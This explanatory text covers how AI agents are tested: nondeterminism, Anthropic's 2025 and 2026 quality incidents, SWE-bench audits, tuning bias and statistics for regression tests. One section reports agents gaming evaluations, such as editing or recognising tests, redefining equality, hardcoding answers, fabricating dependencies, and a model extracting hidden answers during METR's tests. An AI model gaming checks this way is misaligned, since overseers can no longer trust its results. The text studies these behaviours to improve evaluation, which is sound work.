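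Fixing the random seed can make an agent's answer repeatable, but that answer is still only one sample. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of runs of a task at its usual temperature. With a fixed seed, it will succeed every time or fail every time, so ten runs provide no more information than one. Ten different seeds give ten separate results, and the tester can replay any of them. The agent with the fixed seed would look perfect on the Princeton study's consistency measures, but only because every run repeats the same sample.

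Customers also don't repeat requests word for word. Changing a name or adding a comma gives the model a different input, with different scores, so the old seed may now lead to a different answer. The same is true when a developer edits the agent's instructions. If a task passes before the edit and fails after it, the edit may have made the agent less reliable, or the agent may have failed by chance. The developer still needs many runs of each version to tell which.

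Determinism is more useful for testing changes that should not affect the output, such as a new way of sharing requests between identical servers. Any difference in the text is then evidence of a fault, and running each request once can reveal it. However, such a test shows only that two configurations agree. Qin and colleagues point out that their definition of determinism does not require the output to be correct, so a server that made the same mistake every time would satisfy it.

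### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In early August 2025, some users began to complain about worse answers. The complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and the company began investigating only late in the month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults.

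The earliest fault was in routing. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with room for a million tokens of input. These servers gave worse answers to ordinary, shorter requests, but the postmortem does not explain why. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, sent many more requests to these servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a correction to the routing logic on 4 September and finished the rollout to all platforms on 18 September.

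Some users were affected much more than these averages suggest, because a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to return to it with follow-up messages. If 1,000 users each sent ten requests and 0.8% of requests were misrouted independently, about 77 users would have at least one request misrouted. If every user instead stayed on the same server throughout, eight users would have all ten requests misrouted and the other 992 would have none. The real pattern was somewhere in between. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted during the period.

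On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a different fault by misconfiguring its TPU servers. A feature meant to speed up generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic undid the change. It then added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

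The remaining fault was in token selection and traces back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Two steps that should have produced the same most probable token could then produce different ones, and the token was lost. Engineers added a workaround.

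On 25 or 26 August 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), Anthropic released a rewrite that dealt with the precision problem and removed the workaround. The removal exposed a second error in the compiled program. To avoid nonsense, Claude's software draws only from the most probable tokens, usually those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. The software found them with a fast approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results.

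Whether the error appeared also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the error on Haiku 3.5, a small model, and undid the change there on 4 September. It also undid the change for Opus 3 on 12 September after user complaints, and later for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. The company then switched to an exact method, which was only slightly slower, and worked with the compiler's developers on a fix.

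### Why benchmarks and canaries missed the faults

Before these incidents, Anthropic checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers. It also used canary releases, in which a small group gets a new version first so that problems show up before the full release. According to Anthropic, the evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, if a stray character breaks a line of code, the model may repair the line a moment later and still pass the task, though a user would see a slower and stranger session.

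A rare fault is also hard to see in an average. Suppose users normally reject 5% of answers but reject 15% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rejection rate rises to 5.08%. For a canary group that sends 10,000 requests, the standard error is about 0.22 percentage points, too large to detect a rise of 0.08 points. It would take about 300,000 requests for the rise to equal two standard errors, even if the company knew the normal rate exactly. At the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the rejection rate would be 6.6%, and the rise would be easy to detect in the same canary group.

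The routing fault reached that level only when a later, apparently unrelated change made it worse. Engineers could not have predicted this from a canary release of the original change. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change made that day. Symptoms differed across models and platforms, so the reports seemed contradictory, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

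Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live servers. Tests that enter the way users' requests do go through the router, the compiled program and the batches of a busy server. A test sent straight to a correctly configured server cannot reveal that the router is sending other requests to the wrong place. Even so, when 0.8% of requests were being misrouted, a live test of 500 requests would have included only about four misrouted ones. Breaking results down by server type would make such a fault easier to find, because the few bad answers would no longer be mixed with hundreds of good ones. The company also still chooses the test tasks, so live evaluation can miss a fault that appears only on the kinds of requests users make.

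### Could unit tests have caught them?

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who found the most interesting thing about the postmortem to be the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small parts of a program in isolation. He noted that the published test for the compiler error only printed its results, and that the planned remedies relied on more evaluations.

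The objection is strong for routing, because there is one correct server for a request of a given length, and a test can check the choice without running a model. Anthropic fixed the fault in the routing logic, which supports Hearn's view, but to catch the fault, a test would also have had to use the load balancer's live settings.

Token selection is testable too, despite the random draw that follows it. The most probable token must be among the candidates for every prompt, and a program can check this before the draw. Anthropic had known since December 2024 that this token could disappear, so it had good reason to keep a regression test for it. But a simple test could easily have passed, because the faulty code gave correct results on ordinary processors and failed on TPUs only in certain conditions. Engineers would have needed to test the compiled program on the real chips, with many batch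 sizes and model configurations, and without debugging tools.

The character corruption came from the configuration of live servers, so unit tests of the code would probably have missed it. A simple check of the output for foreign characters could have found it if it covered enough text to include a rare error. All of these checks would need to run on each hardware platform. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, also quoted by InfoQ, wondered whether the flexibility of using three platforms justified the harm to development speed and customers.

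### Claude Code in spring 2026

Complaints about Claude returned in March 2026. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed them to three changes in the products built around the model, chiefly Claude Code, and this time not to the servers that run the model.

In one deliberate change, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown that the medium setting gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the loss of quality. Users preferred the better results, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April.

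Another was a programming error that resembles the cases in Hearn's objection. From 26 March, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but it kept doing so at every later turn. The model kept working but lost track of why it had made earlier choices, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd uses of tools. Unit tests, end-to-end tests, human and automated code reviews, and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the error. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the error on 10 April.

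A unit test could have caught this error by setting the clock forward an hour, sending several messages and checking that the deletion happened only once, but someone would have had to think of that sequence beforehand. When Anthropic later had its Opus 4.7 model review the faulty code along with related code, the model found the error, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. This test favoured the automated reviewer because Anthropic chose code it already knew was faulty. The company also did not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

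The last change was a line in the standing instructions that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final reply. Anthropic released it on 16 April after several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April. The earlier evaluations showed no drop because they did not measure whatever the shorter replies had damaged.

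Anthropic said it would run broad evaluations on each model whenever it changes these instructions, and would have more staff use the public version of Claude Code. For changes that might reduce quality, it also plans gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a new version runs for a while before wider release. A soak period of a few days would have included many sessions left idle for an hour. But the company would have had to compare those sessions with the rest to catch the deletion error, because most sessions never triggered it.

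## Writing the tests first: coding agents and SWE-bench

Anthropic's internal tests did not detect the harm done by Claude Code's shorter replies. In test-first development, a team decides what to measure before it makes a change. Programming suits this method because one program can run another and check the result, but even programming tests have often turned out to be wrong.

### From a failing test to a working product

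*Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes test-driven development as a strict cycle called red-green-refactor. Suppose a programmer wants a website to reject passwords with fewer than 12 characters. She first writes a test that submits an 11-character password and expects a rejection. The rule does not exist yet, so the test fails, which many testing tools show in red. She adds the rule and the test turns green. She then tidies the code and reruns the test to make sure it still passes. The red step shows that the test can fail. If it had passed before the rule existed, a later pass would not be evidence that the rule works.

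Evaluation-driven development is the counterpart of test-driven development for AI products. The team writes tasks and graders, measures the current system, changes the prompt, tools or model, and measures again. The baseline is a success rate over several runs rather than a single failing test.

In the procedure from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a team starts with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from its existing manual checks, bug tracker and support requests. Two experts should independently reach the same verdict on any given output. Each task also needs a reference solution that passes all the graders, to prove that the task is possible. If a leading model fails a task in all 100 of 100 runs, a broken task is a more likely cause than an incapable model.

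A small set of tasks is enough at first because early changes tend to have large effects. With 50 tasks and one run each, the standard error is about 7 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. A test of this size can reliably detect a rise from 20% to 60%, but not one from 85% to 88%.

The tasks should cover cases where the system should show a behaviour and cases where it should not, as Anthropic learned when it added web search to its chatbot. Suppose a team writes 20 questions that need a search, such as today's weather, and 20 that do not, such as who founded Apple. At first the assistant never searches, so it scores 50%. The team then tells it to search when in doubt. It now passes all 20 questions that need a search but also searches on 14 of the others, so it scores 65%. With only the first 20 questions, the score would have risen from 0% to 100%, and nobody would have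 noticed the useless searches.

Graders need testing too. Anthropic recommends checking what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid routes that nobody foresaw. Its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. One grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after the company fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, so the faulty grading accounts for only part of the gain. Each run should also start from a clean environment, because in some internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history of earlier runs.

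A new set of tasks should have a low success rate, so there is room to improve. Once the agent has mastered a task, the task can "graduate" to a regression suite, which the team reruns continually and where the success rate should stay close to 100%. With a stochastic system, some tasks will graduate by luck. A task with an 80% success rate has a 33% chance of passing five runs out of five. When it later fails, the team may think something has broken.

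After release, each failure that users report can become a new task. The team confirms that the current version fails the task, fixes the problem, and keeps the task in the suite. The suite then over-represents past failures, so its score does not estimate how often the agent fails in use.

### Should the tests come first?

Husain and Shankar (2025) answer "Generally no" to the question in their title, *Should I practice eval-driven development?* They argue that language models, unlike ordinary software, can fail in endless, unpredictable ways. A team that writes graders before building a feature may get stuck deciding what to measure, or spend its time on failures that never happen. They recommend starting with error analysis: studying the system's actual mistakes and writing graders for those. They make an exception for specific constraints, such as a rule that an assistant must never mention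 competitors.

Xia and colleagues share some of these doubts. They rate test-driven development as poorly suited to agents because it assumes fixed requirements and pass-or-fail results, and mostly ends at release. However, they do not object to early tests, and they propose evaluating agents continuously, before and after release. They based this rating on a review of 134 academic sources and 27 tools, not on an experiment comparing the methods.

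Writing tests early is useful because it forces a team to decide what it wants. Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the AI should handle unusual cases, and that a set of tasks settles the question. A team that waits has to work out its success criteria from a system already in use. Anthropic also writes tasks for features that current models cannot yet handle well. Rerunning these tasks on a new model quickly shows which features have become practical.

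The two sides agree more than they seem to, because Anthropic's first 20 to 50 tasks also come from real failures. They disagree mainly about features that nobody has tried yet, and neither side offers measurements of teams using either approach.

Writing the test first makes most sense when the requirement does not depend on how the system behaves, as with a refund limit, a legal duty or a file format. It also suits failures that are rare but serious. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 1,000, an engineer who reads 100 conversations has a 90% chance of seeing none. Error analysis works better for qualities such as tone or helpfulness, where a team may not know what annoys users until it sees examples. Husain and Shankar's point also applies to some simple faults, such as Claude Code's forgetfulness in March 2026, which nobody had thought to test for.

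### How SWE-bench builds a task

Many programming projects already have large test suites, and the best-known benchmark for coding agents uses them for grading. Open-source programmers keep their code in a repository, usually on GitHub. Users report bugs or request features by opening an issue. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests.

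To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the test files. They ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix, and discarded any task in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

The agent receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but not the new tests. An issue averages 195 words, and the code averages 438,000 lines. After the agent edits the code, the grader runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. It also runs a median of 51 tests of behaviour that should not change. The agent succeeds only if every test passes. The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

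The hidden tests are therefore the real specification, although developers did not write them for that purpose. A developer who writes a test for a pull request can use names and details from the accompanying fix. The test only has to pass for that one fix, whereas a benchmark needs tests that pass for every correct fix and fail for every incorrect one.

### OpenAI's audits

OpenAI recognized some of these problems early. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, and OpenAI wanted to know why progress had slowed.

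OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked the faults they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that the issue did not mention. One test for pylint, a program that checks Python code, imports a function called "get_annotation". An agent that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails.
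- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, all of which were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

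But some models did pass tasks of this kind. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and the software version that introduced it, which suggests that the model was trained on the later code or its release notes.

OpenAI looked for more cases by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for 15 turns. All three could reproduce some original fixes or details of the task descriptions word for word. The audit does not show how much this knowledge raised their scores. It helps more when the tests are faulty, because a model that remembers the original fix also knows the arbitrary names that the tests require.

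OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since the detailed reviews covered only the flagged tasks.

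A top score of 80.3% is hard to interpret if 30% of the tasks are broken. An agent that passed every sound task would score only 70%, so at least 10 points must come from broken ones. Some of those points may be undeserved, because the engineers judged 9.4% of the tasks to have tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution. On other broken tasks, agents may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

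Weak tests had already inflated scores on the original benchmark. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found patches (edits to the code) that passed all the developers' tests but were still wrong. Of the patches that were certainly wrong, 36.4% made additional, faulty changes to the program's behaviour.

Some newer benchmarks keep their tests and reference solutions private so that models cannot learn them in training. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) builds each of its 48 tasks by deleting a research paper's contribution from the paper's code and asking an agent to match it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 58%, and every agent failed the same 16 tasks. The deleted code is evidence that these tasks can be solved. With one run on each of the 48 tasks, the 58% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

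### Tuning against a fixed suite

A suite with perfect tests can still give inflated scores if a team uses it repeatedly to choose between versions. Suppose the team tries 20 wordings of a prompt, and the system has a 70% chance of solving each task whichever wording it gets. On 100 tasks, each wording's score has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the best of the 20 will typically score about 78%. The team keeps that wording and reports an eight-point gain, but its expected score on 100 new tasks is still 70%.

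*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this the winner's curse. It distinguishes the score of the version that happened to win from how well the same tuning method would perform on new data, which is what matters to users. In the paper's tests on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, using the winner's score could change whether a tuned prompt appeared better than the default.

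The inflation can get worse when tuning runs over many rounds. Each round is another chance for a useless change to pass by luck. Later changes also build on earlier results, so the system can adapt to the peculiarities of these tasks. An engineer who reads the failed tasks and adds an instruction for each one may raise the score without helping users whose requests are slightly different.

The usual remedy is a held-out set of tasks that the team does not use for tuning. These tasks play no part in choosing the final version, so its score on them is not inflated by selection for lucky results or by tuning to those particular tasks. This works fully only once, because a team that sees a poor score, makes changes and tests again has started tuning against the held-out set too. A held-out set also does not correct faults that it shares with the tuning set, such as bad graders or an unrealistic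 mix of requests.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reuse a held-out set safely. Its system, REUSE, compares proposed changes with the current version but reveals only whether it has accepted one, not scores or which tasks failed. It also requires stronger evidence in later rounds, because luck could have shaped the search in more ways. With eight proposals a round and a 5% limit on the chance of ever accepting a false improvement, the paper's formulas imply that a change in the first round must win at least 11 tasks and lose none. In round 50, after three accepted changes, a change must win at least 48 and lose none.

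The group tested REUSE on a program that classifies forest cover from map data. A small language model proposed changes over 200 rounds, and the group used a separate set of 50,000 examples to check which accepted changes were real improvements. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were not, compared with none for REUSE, and its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. But its evaluation sets contained 2,000 or 10,000 examples, and a product team with 50 tasks could hardly ever meet the requirement for round 50.

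Evidence about how much tuned agents overfit in practice is mixed. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used programs that automatically improve an agent on one group of command-line tasks, then added new tasks. One of them, GEPA, produced strong gains on the first group but little or no benefit on the new tasks, and sometimes did harm. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) is more reassuring about agents that do machine-learning research. Their successful strategies could be summarized in a short prompt, and a fresh agent could work from that prompt without the validation data. A prompt that short has little room for the answers to particular test items. Researchers have also measured this kind of overfitting directly by building fresh test sets for image classifiers.

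### Agents that pass tests without doing the task

Developers can inflate a system's score by choosing between versions, but a coding agent that can see the tests can also inflate its own score, for example by deleting a failing test or writing code that detects the test's input. Researchers call this behavior by the agent reward hacking.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often coding agents cheat to pass tests in *ImpossibleBench*, using tests that no correct program could pass. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and had a language model alter the tests. In the "one-off" version, the model changed one expected answer, so that a test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it. The agents could read and edit the tests and had up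 to ten attempts. Their instructions were to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

Every pass on these tasks counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognized the test, returned a different answer on the second call, or redefined equality so that a value would match anything.

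The one-off results may overstate dishonesty, because SWE-bench issues are often vague and an agent could reasonably take a test as evidence of what the developers want. An agent that follows the test over the issue description would also do well on the flawed tasks that OpenAI found. This explanation is much weaker for the conflicting version, because no program can satisfy two contradictory tests without cheating, and GPT-5 still passed more than half of those tasks.

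Small changes to the set-up had large effects. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. When Zhong and colleagues let the agent flag a faulty task for a human and stop, GPT-5's rate fell to 9%, though this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Language models that read the transcripts for signs of cheating caught 86–89% of cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. The models tested date from 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones.

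Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) helps to explain this drop. It gave coding agents a series of requests on the same repository, sometimes with the tests from earlier requests visible. For GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the visible tests raised success rates by 4 to 5 percentage points, because they protected existing behaviour and revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on. Making the tests read-only is a compromise that stops an agent from changing them but not from writing code that recognizes them.

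An agent can also write its own tests, and training with a hidden grader may improve them. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which default values had to work in both named and anonymous functions. Before training, the model wrote a solution that supported only anonymous functions, and it tested only those, so all its tests passed but the hidden ones failed. After training, it began with the named example from the specification and then looked for cases that might break its solution, a discipline that programmers get from writing the test before the code.

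Agents can pass visible tests without cheating and still leave the job unfinished. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to a whole operating system. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, such as sorting or grouping records in a database. Hidden tests combined the features, as the specification required. Leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The gap was usually larger for bigger projects and for weaker models. Giving agents more time to refine their work did not reliably close it.

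The paper treats the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, which is too broad. If three features each work in 95% of cases and fail independently, a test that combines them will pass only about 86% of the time, even if the agent tried its best. Other cases are plainly deliberate, such as the agent that was supposed to write a compiler and instead produced 2,900 lines that looked up the answers to the visible tests. Either way, the hidden score is the relevant one for a customer who needs working software.

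Similar behaviour occurs outside programming tests. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) studied agents that install software and found that some replaced missing components with fabricated ones. Explicitly telling the agents not to do this reduced the fabrication but did not end it, and some agents broke the rule just after quoting it. The samples were small, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

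### When the scoring rule decides the result

If an agent cheats on a test, the tester has to decide how to count the run, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that decision changed the result more than twentyfold. In June, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, tested Sol on its suite of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the suite as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

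METR summarizes the results as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that task length is the time a person would need, not the time the model spends.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

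| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

To see why the differences are so large, suppose that ten runs on a 12-hour task produce three honest successes, three honest failures and four attempts at cheating. The success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if the tester discards them, and 70% if they count as successes. The same ten runs can therefore place the 50% horizon below, at or above 12 hours. For Sol, the cheating also affected the longest tasks, which matter most to the estimate. The interval is enormous because discarding those runs left METR with no data on several of these tasks.

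The three ways of scoring runs in which the model cheated measure different things. A customer who wants a legitimate solution should count cheating as failure, but this may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is hard. Counting them as successes measures how well the model can get past the grader, which is useful to know but is not what the tasks were meant to test. All three figures also depend on METR noticing the cheating.

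METR's standard rule, set before it tested Sol, is to count cheating as failure. It still does not consider 11.3 hours, or either of the other figures, a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's post, although METR says it did not change any conclusions in response.

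## Regression tests when the underlying model changes

When a team uses a language model through a provider's API, the provider can replace the model, so the team's product may get worse without any change to its own code. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) studies this problem with a filter for toxic comments.

The study used five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023, and treated each of the ten pairs of an older and a newer model as a possible update. Each model labelled 1,000 online comments and 174 GitHub discussions as toxic or non-toxic. The models ran at temperature zero with four prompts.

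Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 combinations of update, prompt and dataset, and by more than five percentage points in 33 of those. The effect depended heavily on the dataset. The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on the online comments by an average of 11.8 points but lowered it on the GitHub discussions by 16.8.

The effect of a model update also depended on the prompt. In June 2023 OpenAI released a new version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and developers who used that general name got it automatically. On the online comments, the accuracy of the simplest prompt fell from 76.7% to 67.1%, while that of a prompt with two worked examples rose from 73.3% to 77.4%.

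### Answers that flip

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, for example when ten answers in 100 go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right. Ma and colleagues found that 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong across all the updates they studied. Even updates that improved overall accuracy nearly always made at least one correct answer wrong.

Some flips happen by chance. If an agent succeeds on 80% of runs of every task, running the same version twice will give different verdicts on 32% of the tasks. But chance probably doesn't explain most of the flips in the toxicity study. The group also requested each label 20 times at temperature 0.7, and in 63.8% of the regressions the model gave the same label every time.

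Ma and colleagues concluded that single changed answers are too common to count as failed tests, while the overall average is too coarse. In their set of GitHub discussions, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. They recommend testing slices, which are groups of related inputs such as toxic remarks about politics, and failing a slice only if its accuracy falls by more than a set threshold. They also recommend tracking prompt versions along with model versions. Their own slices relied on other researchers' existing labels for the discussions. *CASPER* (2026) proposes an automated way to find slices in datasets without such labels.

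The slices in the toxicity study were small. Only about 19 of the toxic GitHub discussions concerned politics, so one changed label would move that slice's accuracy by five points. Accuracy was also a poor measure for the online comments because only 41 in 1,000 were toxic. A program that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, higher than any combination of model and prompt in the study. The group reports similar results for F1, a score that accounts for both missed toxic comments and false alarms.

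The models are now obsolete, but unannounced changes have continued. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. The method requests a single token and compares the probabilities the model assigns to it over time. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable.

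*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests only whether a model's parameters have changed, not whether the model has become worse. A team can rerun its regression tests when this method detects a change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends also rerunning them after changes to the prompt templates or the document collection.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

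A team first has to decide how large a fall in the success rate it will tolerate. That margin turns a confidence interval for the fall into one of three verdicts:

- **Fail:** the whole interval is above the margin.
- **Pass:** the whole interval is below the margin.
- **Inconclusive:** the interval includes the margin, so the team needs more runs or a human decision.

The number of runs depends on the success rates and on the errors that the team will accept. For independent runs and a margin of zero, it is

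n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of runs of each version, and p₁ and p₂ are the old and new success rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For a fall from 90% to 85%,

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 680

Detecting a fall to 80% would take about 200 runs of each version, while detecting a fall to 89% would take about 14,700. A suite of a few dozen tasks, each run once, will usually miss a five-point loss.

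A margin above zero raises the cost. If the team tolerates a fall of two points, a true fall of five exceeds the margin by only three. Replacing 0.05 with 0.03 in the last term gives about 1,900 runs of each version. The table shows some verdicts for a two-point margin and an old success rate of 90%:

| Runs of each version | New success rate | 95% interval for the fall | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
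| 680 | 85% | 1.5 to 8.5 points | Inconclusive |
| 1,900 | 85% | 2.9 to 7.1 points | Fail |
| 680 | 90% | −3.2 to 3.2 points | Inconclusive |
| 1,900 | 90% | −1.9 to 1.9 points | Pass |

With 680 runs, the team cannot rule out a fall of more than two points even when the two versions score the same. An ordinary significance test would show "no significant difference", which a team could easily mistake for evidence that the new version is safe. A pass also covers only the qualities that the tests measure, and this limitation mattered in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

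### Running both versions on the same tasks

The formula treats the two sets of runs as unrelated, but teams normally give both versions the same tasks and can learn more by comparing the results task by task.

Suppose each version attempts the same 1,000 tasks once. The old version passes 800 and the new one 785. If we treat the results as independent samples, the 1.5-point difference has a standard error of 1.8 points, so it could easily be chance. But suppose the two versions got the same result on 955 tasks, while 30 tasks went from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass. If neither version were better, each of those 45 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 30 or more going from pass to fail would be 1.8%. This is fairly strong evidence of a regression.

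This is a one-sided form of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies it to changes that make a model cheaper to run, such as storing its numbers with fewer digits. One such change lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 0.79 points over several benchmarks. The drop looked like noise when each version had its own error bar, but the paired test showed that flips this lopsided would occur only about 0.002% of the time if the versions were equally accurate. With enough tasks, the test could detect drops as small as 0.3 points.

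Tasks on which both versions always agree use resources without helping to tell the versions apart. Kübler and colleagues therefore suggest removing tasks that are unlikely to flip, and they cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the flips. But the reduced set no longer measures overall accuracy, and a very different update could cause failures on some of the removed tasks.

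Pairing helps most when the versions are similar and each handles a given task consistently. In Kübler and colleagues' typical case, with accuracy near 50% and flips on 10% of tasks, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error 2.2 times too large. A team would then need five times as many tasks to reach the same precision.

Pairing helps less with an erratic agent because it removes only the variance between tasks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on τ-bench's airline tasks, the variances calculated earlier were 0.11 between tasks and 0.13 between runs. If a new version had the same success rate on each task, pairing single runs would reduce the standard error of the difference by only about a quarter. For an agent that succeeds on 80% of runs of every task, pairing would not reduce the standard error.

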